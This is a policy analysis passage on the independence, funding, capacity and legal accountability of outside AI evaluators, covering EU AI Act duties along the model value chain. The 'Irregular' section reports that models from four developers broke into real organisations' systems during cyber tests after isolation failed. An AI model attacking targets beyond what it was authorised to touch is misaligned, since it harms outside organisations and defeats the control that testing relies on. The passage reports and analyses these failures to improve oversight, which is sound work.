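Some of the signatories work for evaluators such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and the ban on other business would exclude some of those evaluators' largest potential competitors. That is a reason to test the condition on a real case, though it doesn't make the condition wrong.

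The letter cites AEF-1, a more detailed standard for outside evaluations, as an example of suitable terms. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has serious loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns part of them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors to evaluators can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

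Longer disclosure forms and a waiting period before changing jobs would address most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, because disclosure doesn't remove an evaluator's incentive to be lenient in order to be given access again. A law guaranteeing access would remove that incentive, and a contract fixing several years of access in advance might too.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

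On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would lead embedded evaluation at Anthropic. Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to expose flaws, and will also assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

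Anthropic chose Accenture mainly because the firm helps businesses and governments use AI in many industries, and so understands how models behave in practice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly "given the importance and urgency of this work". Anthropic says that there is no settled system yet for funding independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

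The direct payment does not by itself break the Forum's conditions, which rule out only payment that depends on the findings. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide, and this almost certainly counts as "significant". If the group helps customers adopt Claude, as seems likely, a damaging report from Faculty could cost Accenture sales.

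Anthropic applies a more lenient test. It wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it may well pass this test, and it might even meet the Code's definition, which is also about dependence. The Forum's condition is better here, because an evaluator can be biased by wanting to keep a client it could survive losing. Arthur Andersen had many clients besides Enron, but it still ignored problems at Enron to keep it as a client.

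Accenture's work can still be useful despite the conflict. If Faculty reports that it broke through Claude's safeguards, readers can believe it, since a business partner has no obvious reason to invent bad news. A report that the safeguards held is much less reassuring, so someone without Accenture's interests should repeat at least part of the test.

Anthropic has also given METR's team employee-like access, and METR plans to use its own funding. The Accenture deal is not exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. The arrangement would be reasonable if METR and SecureBio covered the most serious risks and Accenture added to their work, but weak if Accenture became the only evaluator for a risk.

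### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. When OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, a spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, suspected that the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators.

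Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to him or to third parties. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed the two men's account. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and called collaboration with independent safety organisations a core part of its safety work.

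The two explanations can both be true. If an employee gives an evaluator a document that managers have not approved for sharing, the company can call it a breach of confidentiality while the employee calls it cooperation. The public statements don't show whether something like this happened, or whether the information justified a dismissal.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators nothing. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, but does not expressly ask them to protect staff who speak to evaluators. A developer could close this gap by agreeing in writing with the evaluator on what employees may discuss, and promising not to retaliate against anyone who keeps to the agreement. OpenAI's November principles provide for a protocol on conversations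 with staff, which will help only if employees trust it.

### Ways to pay for evaluation

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether they will keep getting work. That depends largely on who pays for audits and who assigns them.

| Source of money | What it cures | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
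| Fees from the developer | The shortage of money, quickly | The developer can choose a lenient evaluator and drop a critical one |
| Donations | The developer's control over the evaluator's income | Dependence on donors, and on the developer for access |
| A levy on all developers | The link between one developer's payments and the findings about it | The developer's choice of evaluator, unless the fund makes that choice |
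| A public body that pays and assigns evaluators | The developer's control over both payment and choice | Political pressure, limited budgets, and the need for legal access |

Having developers pay evaluators directly is the quickest way to expand the field, since developers have the money and want the work done. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping" their work. Fathom wants governments to license evaluators, and helped draft the part of the federal Frontier Act that deals with this. Licensing can remove the worst evaluators from the market, but developers can still choose the most lenient of those that remain.

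METR relies on donations and, according to The Straits Times, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It says it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports similar attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

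A donor with a stake in Anthropic gains if Anthropic does well, so depending on that donor could make an evaluator too lenient. Many effective altruists fear an AI catastrophe, so closeness to the movement could also make an evaluator too alarmed. Disclosure helps with both biases, as long as it covers the donors' investments as well as the evaluator's own. Donors can also leave gaps in what gets evaluated without biasing anyone, for example by funding work on loss of control but not on manipulation.

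If a levy required Alder to pay €1 million a year into a common fund whatever its evaluators found, Alder could not save money by punishing one of them. Industries have paid for their own inspections before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, and that the association grew into the safety inspection system known as TÜV.

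The comparison has a limit. A brewer whose boiler exploded lost his own brewery, so he wanted a strict inspector. Much of the harm from Alder's model would fall on hospitals and their patients, so developers who ran the fund together might prefer lenient evaluators. The fund would therefore have to be run by somebody other than the developers.

A public body could collect the money and assign the evaluators. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool funds, and her organisation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Having a public body assign evaluators would take the choice away from Alder, as would the Californian experts' idea of having the state assign auditors. Of the four arrangements, this one does the most for independence but is the slowest to set up. It would achieve little if Alder could still refuse the assigned evaluator access to its systems.

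Until such a body exists, developers can reduce the problem by contract. Alder could pay its evaluator for three years in advance and give up the right to cancel the contract because of a finding. Alder would still have chosen the evaluator, but would have much less power over it afterwards.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

In August METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. The comparison probably exaggerates METR's growth, because donors may pay their commitments over several years. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million.

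Accenture's work could involve much larger sums. If Anthropic spread its planned $1 billion evenly over five years, it would spend $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR's donors committed in those six months. Much of the new money for evaluation may therefore come from a developer and its business partner.

METR's list of model assessments shows how few releases a well-known evaluator can cover. It has nine entries for 2025 and two for 2026 up to 22 September (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5). It doesn't include GPT-5.5, which the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo tested. The drop doesn't mean METR did less work, because in 2026 it also worked on its Frontier Risk Report, its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the Hugging Face investigation. But deeper investigations seem to leave less time for assessing individual models.

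The work is also unevenly spread. METR carried out 12 of the 15 assessments on the list since 2023 in partnership with a developer, always OpenAI or Anthropic, but its Frontier Risk Report did include Google and Meta.

The number of people needed to meet the Code's requirements depends on how deep the evaluations go. Suppose ten providers, the middle of the drafters' estimate, each release three models a year that need a full assessment, and an outside team spends four weeks on each of the four mandatory risks. That makes 120 evaluations and 480 team-weeks of work. If each team works 46 weeks a year, 11 teams of four, or 44 people, could do it.

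That is about the size of METR, but in practice the field would need more people, because developers tend to release models at similar times and an expert in network intrusion can't fill in for a biologist. The exemption for similarly safe models would reduce the number somewhat, but the number would rise by far more if hundreds of models passed the threshold.

Embedded evaluation takes many more people. METR has six people at Anthropic, mainly working on risks from the company's own use of its models. If ten developers each hosted six people for each of the four risks, they would need 240 specialists. Kevin Werbach, who directs a centre on accountable AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the supply of evaluators is "not robust enough right now". The AI Office selected only 20 organisations for its July workshop, and some of those may study evaluation without doing any.

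Demand will grow further when Illinois begins to require independent audits in 2028. Auditors who check whether a company followed its procedures need different skills from people who attack its models, so the two groups overlap only partly. But both groups need people who understand how frontier developers work, and many of them already work for the developers.

Stricter independence rules would make the shortage of evaluators worse, at least for a few years. Suppose 60 qualified people apply to an evaluator and 25 of them left a developer within the past two years. A two-year cooling-off period would exclude all 25, including some of those who know best where to look for faults. It would be better to let them evaluate other developers' models and require them to sell their shares as soon as they can.

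Because there are so few evaluators, the same organisation also assesses several competing developers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, according to The Straits Times. If METR's method has a fault, every developer it assesses could get the same wrong answer. A second team at each developer, using different methods, would catch some of these mistakes but raise the number of embedded specialists in the example from 240 to 480.

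## Who answers when delegated work fails

In 2026, a mistake at one outside evaluator, the Israeli security firm Irregular, affected four developers. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during cyber tests involving the firm. The Hugging Face attack was a separate case that began in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

### The Irregular cases

Irregular built the test environments and invented the companies the models were supposed to attack. One invented name matched a real web address. Some of the environments were connected to the internet, though none should have been. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this was false.

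| Developer | Who alerted it | When the public learned | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own staff, from 23 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular |
| OpenAI | Irregular, on 29 July | 4 August, from OpenAI | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | Irregular | 5 August, first from a news report | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
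| Google | Irregular, in late July | 18 September, first from a news report | Gemini mistook real websites for authorised targets |

Anthropic reviewed its test runs only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In six of the 141,006 runs, it found that a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations affected. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case. Irregular seems to have learned of the fault in its own environments from Anthropic, its customer.

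The developers' accounts differ most on blame. Meta named Irregular as the cause, according to Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Anthropic said both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand and reviewed the records more thoroughly, and promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. These explanations are compatible, since Irregular may have made the mistake and its customers may have failed to check for it.

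Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It then promised more monitoring of tests and stricter checks on its suppliers. Meta promised a full retrospective. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google worked with Irregular on changes to its testing procedures and made sure the three companies knew Gemini had entered their systems.

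ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had not thought a public announcement necessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini did stop once it recognised that the systems were real, but it had already entered them. The test's isolation had failed, and the public had reason to know about that whatever the model did next. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four separate announcements made one supplier's fault look like a series of breakouts by different models.

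In August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later published findings without a total count of incidents or dates for its corrections, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular said the disclosed cases came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three. If Anthropic is right, a customer that relied on Irregular's summary might have checked too few of its own test runs.

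The UK AI Security Institute handled a similar problem more openly. After models took unauthorised actions in its tests, it named the models, reported how many incidents occurred and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Suppose Alder's evaluator makes the same mistake, and Alder-1 shuts down a real clinic's computers during a test. The AI Office may want to know whether Alder met its duties. The clinic and its patients may want compensation. Alder and the evaluator may disagree about which of them should pay. Different rules apply to each of these disputes, so the evaluator could owe Alder money even though only Alder had to answer to the AI Office.

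#### To the regulator

The AI Act's duties fall on the provider. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts the key actors in the value chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and an outside evaluator is none of these. The AI Office therefore sent its August requests for information to providers, even when the questions concerned external evaluations. It made these requests under Article 91 of the Act, which lets the Commission demand documents from a model's provider. As Mondaq notes, a provider risks a fine if its answers are incorrect or incomplete.

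Alder would therefore have to explain a test environment that it had neither built nor run. It might be unable to do so if its contract gave it no right to the evaluator's records.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that even the Code cannot discharge the provider's legal duty. A private contract therefore cannot discharge it either.

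The evaluator's mistake could still affect the penalty. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for an intentional or negligent infringement. If Alder chose a competent evaluator, checked the internet connections and read the logs, it could argue that it had not been negligent, though it would still have to correct the problem. If it had checked nothing, that argument would be weak.

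Alder might also have to report the incident. The Code gives signatories five days to file an initial report after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The Irregular cases might not all have qualified. But because the five days start only when Alder learns of a breach, an evaluator that waits three weeks to tell Alder also keeps the AI Office uninformed for three weeks, without causing Alder to miss the deadline.

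#### To the people harmed

The clinic never signed the contract between Alder and the evaluator, so its terms do not bind the clinic. The clinic could sue either company or both. When The Record examined the Irregular cases, no such lawsuit was public, and neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether the affected organisations were considering one.

In the United States, a company is generally not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, lists many exceptions, including one for work that carries a special danger the company knows about. Running a capable hacking model without its usual safeguards looks like such work, although no court appears to have decided this. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an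 AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. After the events of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that this danger was unforeseeable.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, and it cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Its liability is not reduced if someone else also contributed to the harm. If criminals used a released version of Alder-1 to shut down a hospital, injured patients who could prove a defect could therefore claim full compensation from Alder, regardless of what its evaluator had missed.

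The directive would help much less with accidents in testing, which often involve a model not yet on the market. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so if a model broke into a company's website, the company would have to rely on national negligence rules. Those rules vary, and the Commission has dropped its plan for a separate directive on AI liability.

The law treats an evaluator that causes an accident differently from one that reaches a wrong conclusion. An evaluator that leaves a test connected to the internet creates the danger itself. If it wrongly reports that Alder-1 is harmless, the harm also depends on Alder's decision to release the model and on the criminals who use it. Patients would have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, which will usually be harder after a wrong report than after an accident.

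#### Between the companies

A contract can shift the cost of a failure through an indemnity, in which one company promises to cover another's losses. Insurance may cover part of the cost. But the company can reimburse only as much as it and its insurer can pay. Suppose patients win €30 million from Alder, and the evaluator has promised to reimburse up to €20 million. If the evaluator has €10 million of insurance and €3 million of its own, Alder recovers €13 million and bears the other €17 million. Many evaluators are small. Irregular, one of the better funded, raised $80 million last year and has said that it generates millions in annual revenue, according to Griffin and Metz. That money would not cover the damage from a serious attack on a hospital network.

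Large indemnities could also make evaluations worse. An evaluator that had to pay for every risk it missed would have a reason to test very little, or to call every model dangerous. It would be better to make evaluators pay for carelessness in running tests, such as poor isolation or leaked data, but not for honest conclusions that turn out to be wrong.

A contract can also secure information. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises the question of whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty set-up three months later could tell a customer which of its tests were affected. The evaluator would need records of the version and settings used in every run. Alder should ask for those records, notice of any fault within a fixed time, and the right to inspect the environment itself. Alder would keep its duty, and these clauses would make it possible to fulfil.

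### Who inside the company must own the risk

If nobody at Alder is in charge of outsourced tests, each department can assume that another has checked them. Commitment 8 of the Code should prevent this by requiring signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risk internally. On 28 October the European Commission published a study of how to interpret the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The study focuses on this allocation, on the grounds that it most needs clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for providers.

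The study interprets the Code as lawyers interpret other EU rules, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the measure. It also applies two general principles. Proportionality means a rule should not demand more than its aim requires, so a provider with 40 staff would not need the same committees as one with 4,000. *Effet utile* means reading a rule so that it has practical effect.

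*Effet utile* counts against making an outside evaluator the owner of a risk. If Alder's Framework named its cyber evaluator as the owner of cyber risk, the allocation would have no practical effect, because the evaluator could not stop a training run or withdraw Alder-1.

It would make sense for Alder's head of research to own the risk of an outsourced cyber test, because that executive decides to run a dangerous model and could cancel the test. The chief risk officer would check that the evaluator was suitable and that somebody had tested the isolation. Internal audit would examine whether these checks took place, and a board committee would ask about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also separates the first two roles. Under its criteria, the executive risk officer should make sure the process runs properly but should not own the risk.

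The Code's requirement of suitable resources should mean that, for outsourced work, the risk officer can get the evaluator's logs and has staff who understand them. Otherwise the officer could be personally in charge of checking tests that nobody at Alder could check.

### How other industries divide responsibility

#### Drug trials

Drug companies often pay contract research organisations to run clinical trials. The guideline ICH E6(R3), adopted in January 2025 by a council of drug regulators and industry associations, lets the sponsor of a trial transfer any or all of its trial activities to a service provider. The sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for that work, including for participants' safety and the reliability of the data.

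The guideline also requires the sponsor to assess whether a service provider is suitable, and to oversee important work even when the provider subcontracts it. The provider must report incidents that could affect participants or results. An AI developer could adopt these duties almost unchanged. If similar duties had covered the Irregular tests, someone at each developer would have had to verify the isolation instead of assuming it.

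The comparison with drug trials is weaker when it comes to who bears the risk. Trial volunteers know the risk and have consented to it, whereas the organisations that the models attacked had not agreed to anything. AI tests therefore need to protect outsiders more strongly than a sponsor's duty protects trial participants.

#### Banks and their technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial companies since January 2025. Under Article 28, a bank that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, investigate a supplier before signing, and plan how it would leave. Contracts for important functions must also give the bank the right to inspect the supplier.

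Article 29 of DORA requires banks to consider how much they would depend on one supplier that is hard to replace. But a single bank cannot easily tell how many competitors use the same supplier. DORA therefore lets the EU's financial supervisors designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. The supervisors can inspect these suppliers, make recommendations, and impose daily penalties if they withhold information.

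This is probably the most useful model for the problem Irregular exposed. All four developers could have checked their own contracts perfectly and still not known that they shared a weak point. A supervisor with a register of evaluators would have known whom to warn on 27 July. The model fits evaluators less well than banks' suppliers, because evaluators have to criticise their customers as well as keep a service running, so a supervisor that told them how to test could weaken their independence.

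#### Large online platforms

The Digital Services Act comes closest to the AI Act in subject. Under Article 34, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, and Article 37 requires them to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense.

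The auditor must give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform decides whether to follow the auditor's recommendations, but within one month it must adopt a report that says how it will follow them or why it won't. A firm can't be the auditor if it sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters audited in the previous year, or if it has audited the platform for more than ten years in a row. Under these rules, Accenture's other business with Anthropic might have disqualified it as an auditor, depending on how closely that business was related to the matters it would audit.

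Under Article 67 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can also demand information about a suspected infringement from auditors, and it can fine them for misleading answers. A favourable audit does not prevent it from acting against the platform. The AI Act gives the Commission no similar power over evaluators. If it did, the AI Office could have sent its questions about the Irregular tests to Irregular.

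An audited platform is already in public use, so researchers and users can see some of its failures and compare them with the auditor's opinion. They have much less to compare when the auditor assesses an unreleased AI model.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software acting on a faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees whom it authorised to act on its behalf.

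In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported conflicts of interest among these employees and said that Boeing had withheld crucial information. In one of Boeing's own simulator tests, a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay that Boeing knew could be catastrophic. Some of the authorised employees knew about the test, but the FAA did not.

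Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it. The law forbids managers to interfere with those employees. It also restricts delegation for critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume part of the final sign-off for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

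Boeing had to pay despite the certificate. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the government. A court dismissed the charge in 2025 under a later agreement. Boeing also accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in the second crash. The FAA was harder to sue because the US Supreme Court had held, in a 1984 case about the airline Varig, that federal law protects the government from claims over how it chooses to check aircraft.

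The comparison with AI is imperfect because the FAA handed a public task to the manufacturer, while an AI developer hands its own task to an outsider. The closer parallel is between the FAA and the AI Office, which relies heavily on Model Reports that developers write about their own models. Aviation also has detailed design standards, built up over decades, that a delegate can check an aircraft against. Even a fully independent AI evaluator would have few comparable standards to apply.

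### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP needed approval of its quality system to sell the implants in the EU, and it got that approval from TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV Rheinland announced its inspections in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence each time. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

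PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland. PIP's insurance helped little because it covered only operations in France. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not forbid that restriction. Alder's patients would face a similar problem if Alder went bankrupt and its insurance excluded their country.

The courts took years to decide what a certifier owes to patients. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the implants, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court left national law to decide whether a careless certifier must compensate patients.

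Germany's highest civil court rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim later that year. In another case in 2020, it ruled that the certification rules also protect patients, so a certifier that negligently breaks them can be liable. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland had argued throughout that it too was a victim of PIP's fraud.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made inspections harder to evade by requiring certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test product samples. It also requires certifiers to have liability insurance and manufacturers to be able to cover their own potential liability.

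PIP could not legally sell its implants without TÜV Rheinland's certificate. No AI evaluator has that role in the EU, since a provider may release a model despite an unfavourable report. A patient harmed by Alder-1 would therefore find it harder than the PIP victims did to argue that the evaluator's legal role was to protect her. Inspectors could also have cut open an implant and compared its contents with PIP's paperwork. An AI evaluator has no comparably simple way to prove that the developer hid something, even after weeks of testing.

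### Whether delegation dilutes responsibility

When two organisations share a task, each may work less carefully because it expects the other to find any mistakes. Suppose Alder, working alone, would notice 90% of serious faults in a test environment, and an evaluator would notice 80%. If they check independently and just as carefully, together they miss only 2% of the faults. But if both relax, so that Alder notices 50% and the evaluator 60%, together they miss 20%, twice as many as Alder would have missed alone.

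The Irregular cases support this worry. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the open connection, although either could have found it by checking. The cases also show how easily a developer can direct attention to its supplier when something goes wrong, as Meta did. But these are only the failures that became public. Nobody has counted how often an outside evaluator caught a mistake that the developer would have missed, though METR's work at Anthropic is one clear example.

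The opposite view is that delegation adds a second organisation that can answer for its work. An evaluator has its own reputation and often some insurance, and a dispute between two companies can reveal facts that one company would have kept to itself. After PIP went bankrupt, its victims were better off because they could still sue a solvent certifier.

That benefit depends on the law giving somebody a claim against the second organisation. DORA and the Digital Services Act give regulators such a claim, and the German ruling of 2020 gives one to patients. The AI Act gives neither regulators nor those harmed a claim against evaluators. In the EU, delegation therefore adds someone who can check the developer's work, but so far it adds little accountability.

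*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) sensibly gives companies along the value chain responsibility for the tasks they have the information and ability to act on, particularly when they have substantially more of either than others. By the same reasoning, an evaluator that builds a test environment should answer for keeping it isolated, and the developer for checking it and for what it does with the results.

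Lawmakers could amend the AI Act to require evaluators to report serious test accidents directly to the AI Office and answer its questions, while leaving the provider's own duties intact. This would add some cost to a profession already short of people. Unlimited liability for wrong conclusions would add far more, and would probably drive out small independent evaluators first.

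## How regulators judge mitigation along the AI value chain

The AI Act makes the provider responsible for a model's systemic risks, but other companies often host the model, change it or build products on it before it reaches users. Each of these companies can add safeguards, and some can remove existing ones. The AI Office therefore has to consider what they are likely to do when it judges a provider's measures.

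### One model and four companies

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, keeps a copy of Alder-1 with a cloud host, which rents access to business customers. One customer, Birch, trains its copy further to make it better at testing networks for weaknesses. Cedar builds a security assistant on Birch's version and sells it to hospitals.

| Company | Mitigations it can apply | What it cannot easily do |
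|---|---|---|
| Alder, the developer | Remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, supply filters, vet customers, restrict uses in the licence | See how hospitals use Cedar's product |
| The cloud host | Protect the weights, control who can log in, run a filter, cut off a customer | Change how the model behaves |
| Birch, the modifier | Choose its training data carefully, repeat the refusal training, test the new version | Find out everything that Alder trained the model on |
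| Cedar, the product company | Limit the model's tools and permissions, make a person approve risky actions, monitor whole sessions | Repair a weakness in the model itself |

Under the Code, Alder has to consider the software it can reasonably foresee others building around its model, because that software can make safeguards more or less effective. Alder could therefore take account of Cedar's approval step in its assessment, but only if it has good reason to believe Cedar will keep that step.

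Hosting a model does not by itself make a company its provider. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, and the developer, not the repository's owner, is the provider.

Cedar could become the model's provider without training anything. If Alder had supplied the model only outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use in the EU, but Cedar sold its assistant there anyway, the Commission would treat Cedar as the provider of the model inside it. Cedar would then have to assess the systemic risks of a model it did not build and whose weights it may never have held. It therefore has a strong reason to read the licence before selling the assistant in the EU.

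### What the provider has to tell the others

Under Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, a provider must prepare documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, and keep it up to date. The documentation has to help them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
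- the acceptable-use policy and the licence
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the technical means a company needs to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data.

Providers of freely licensed open models are exempt from this duty, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Annex XII does not mention safeguards or how well they work. Cedar could argue that a filter's weakness is a limitation of the model and that Alder must therefore disclose it. This seems right if the weakness could harm hospitals, but Cedar would be safer with a clause in its contract. The duty is also owed only to companies that build AI systems, so a host that only runs the model may have no right to the documentation.

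According to Samwald and colleagues, signatories recognise that cooperating with licensees and modifiers may involve agreements to share information about risks. A useful agreement would list each safeguard that Alder's assessment depends on and the company that runs it, and would require notice before anyone changes a safeguard. Without one, Birch and Cedar may not know which of Alder's safeguards they have to keep.

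If Alder withheld the documentation that the Act does require, Cedar could complain to the AI Office. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has opened a reporting channel for companies in Cedar's position.

### When one company removes a safeguard another relied on

Suppose Alder trained its model to refuse 90% of harmful requests and added a filter that blocks 95% of the rest. Of every 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the refusals and 5 of those get past the filter, which Alder finds acceptable.

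Birch trains the model further to help with break-ins, because network testers need that help. As a side effect, the model now refuses only 20% of harmful requests. If the filter blocks the same share as before, 40 of the 1,000 harmful requests get through. Birch isn't worried, because it knows Alder supplied a filter.

Then hospital staff complain that the filter blocks legitimate security work, and Cedar switches it off. Cedar isn't worried either, because Alder's documentation says the model refuses harmful requests. Now 800 of the 1,000 get through. Each company made a reasonable decision given what it knew, but together they removed almost all the protection.

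A material change in how others use or integrate a model is one of the Code's grounds for updating the Model Report and repeating the full assessment.

Alder must finish that assessment before it releases a change of its own, but when someone else makes the change, Alder only has to act within a reasonable time after becoming aware of it. Alder might not find out for months, because neither Birch nor Cedar has an obvious reason to mention what it did. Alder therefore needs a way to find out, such as a signal from the host whenever a customer disables the filter.

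How much Alder can do afterwards depends on who holds the weights. If a host holds them under a contract with Alder, Alder can have the host cut off Cedar's access. If Alder has published the weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can train away the model's refusals or run it without the filter.

The AI Office may also be unable to deal with Cedar directly. It supervises AI products when the same company provides both the product and the model. Cedar uses another company's model, so a national authority would normally supervise its assistant. The AI Office could ask Alder why its assessment depended on a filter that customers could switch off.

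### When a modifier becomes a provider

If Birch modifies another company's model, it takes on Article 55 duties only if the modification is large enough to make it the provider of the modified version. The AI Act does not specify how large that is, so the European Commission set its own test in the July 2025 guidelines. A modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model as an indication of such a change.

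Suppose Alder used 3×10²⁵ operations to train Alder-1. Birch's cutoff is one third of that, or 10²⁵. If Birch doesn't know Alder's figure and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces it with 10²⁵, the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which lowers Birch's cutoff to about 3.3×10²⁴.

| Operations Birch uses | Share of the original | If Birch knows Alder's figure | If Birch can neither know nor estimate it |
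|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10²⁴ | 7% | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5×10²⁴ | 17% | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2×10²⁵ | 40% | Provider | Provider |

In the middle row, Birch's position depends entirely on whether it can find out how much computing power Alder used. Annex XII does not require Alder to tell customers this, so Birch should ask before starting.

If Birch generates 100 practice examples with an AI model, keeps the best ten and does not publish the rest, it must count the computing power used for all 100. It need not count computing power used for tests that only measure the model. Its estimate may be wrong by up to 30%, so an estimate of 9×10²⁴ could mean a true figure of 1.17×10²⁵, which is above the threshold. A modifier that close to the threshold would be wise to prepare as if it were a provider.

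#### What changes for the modifier

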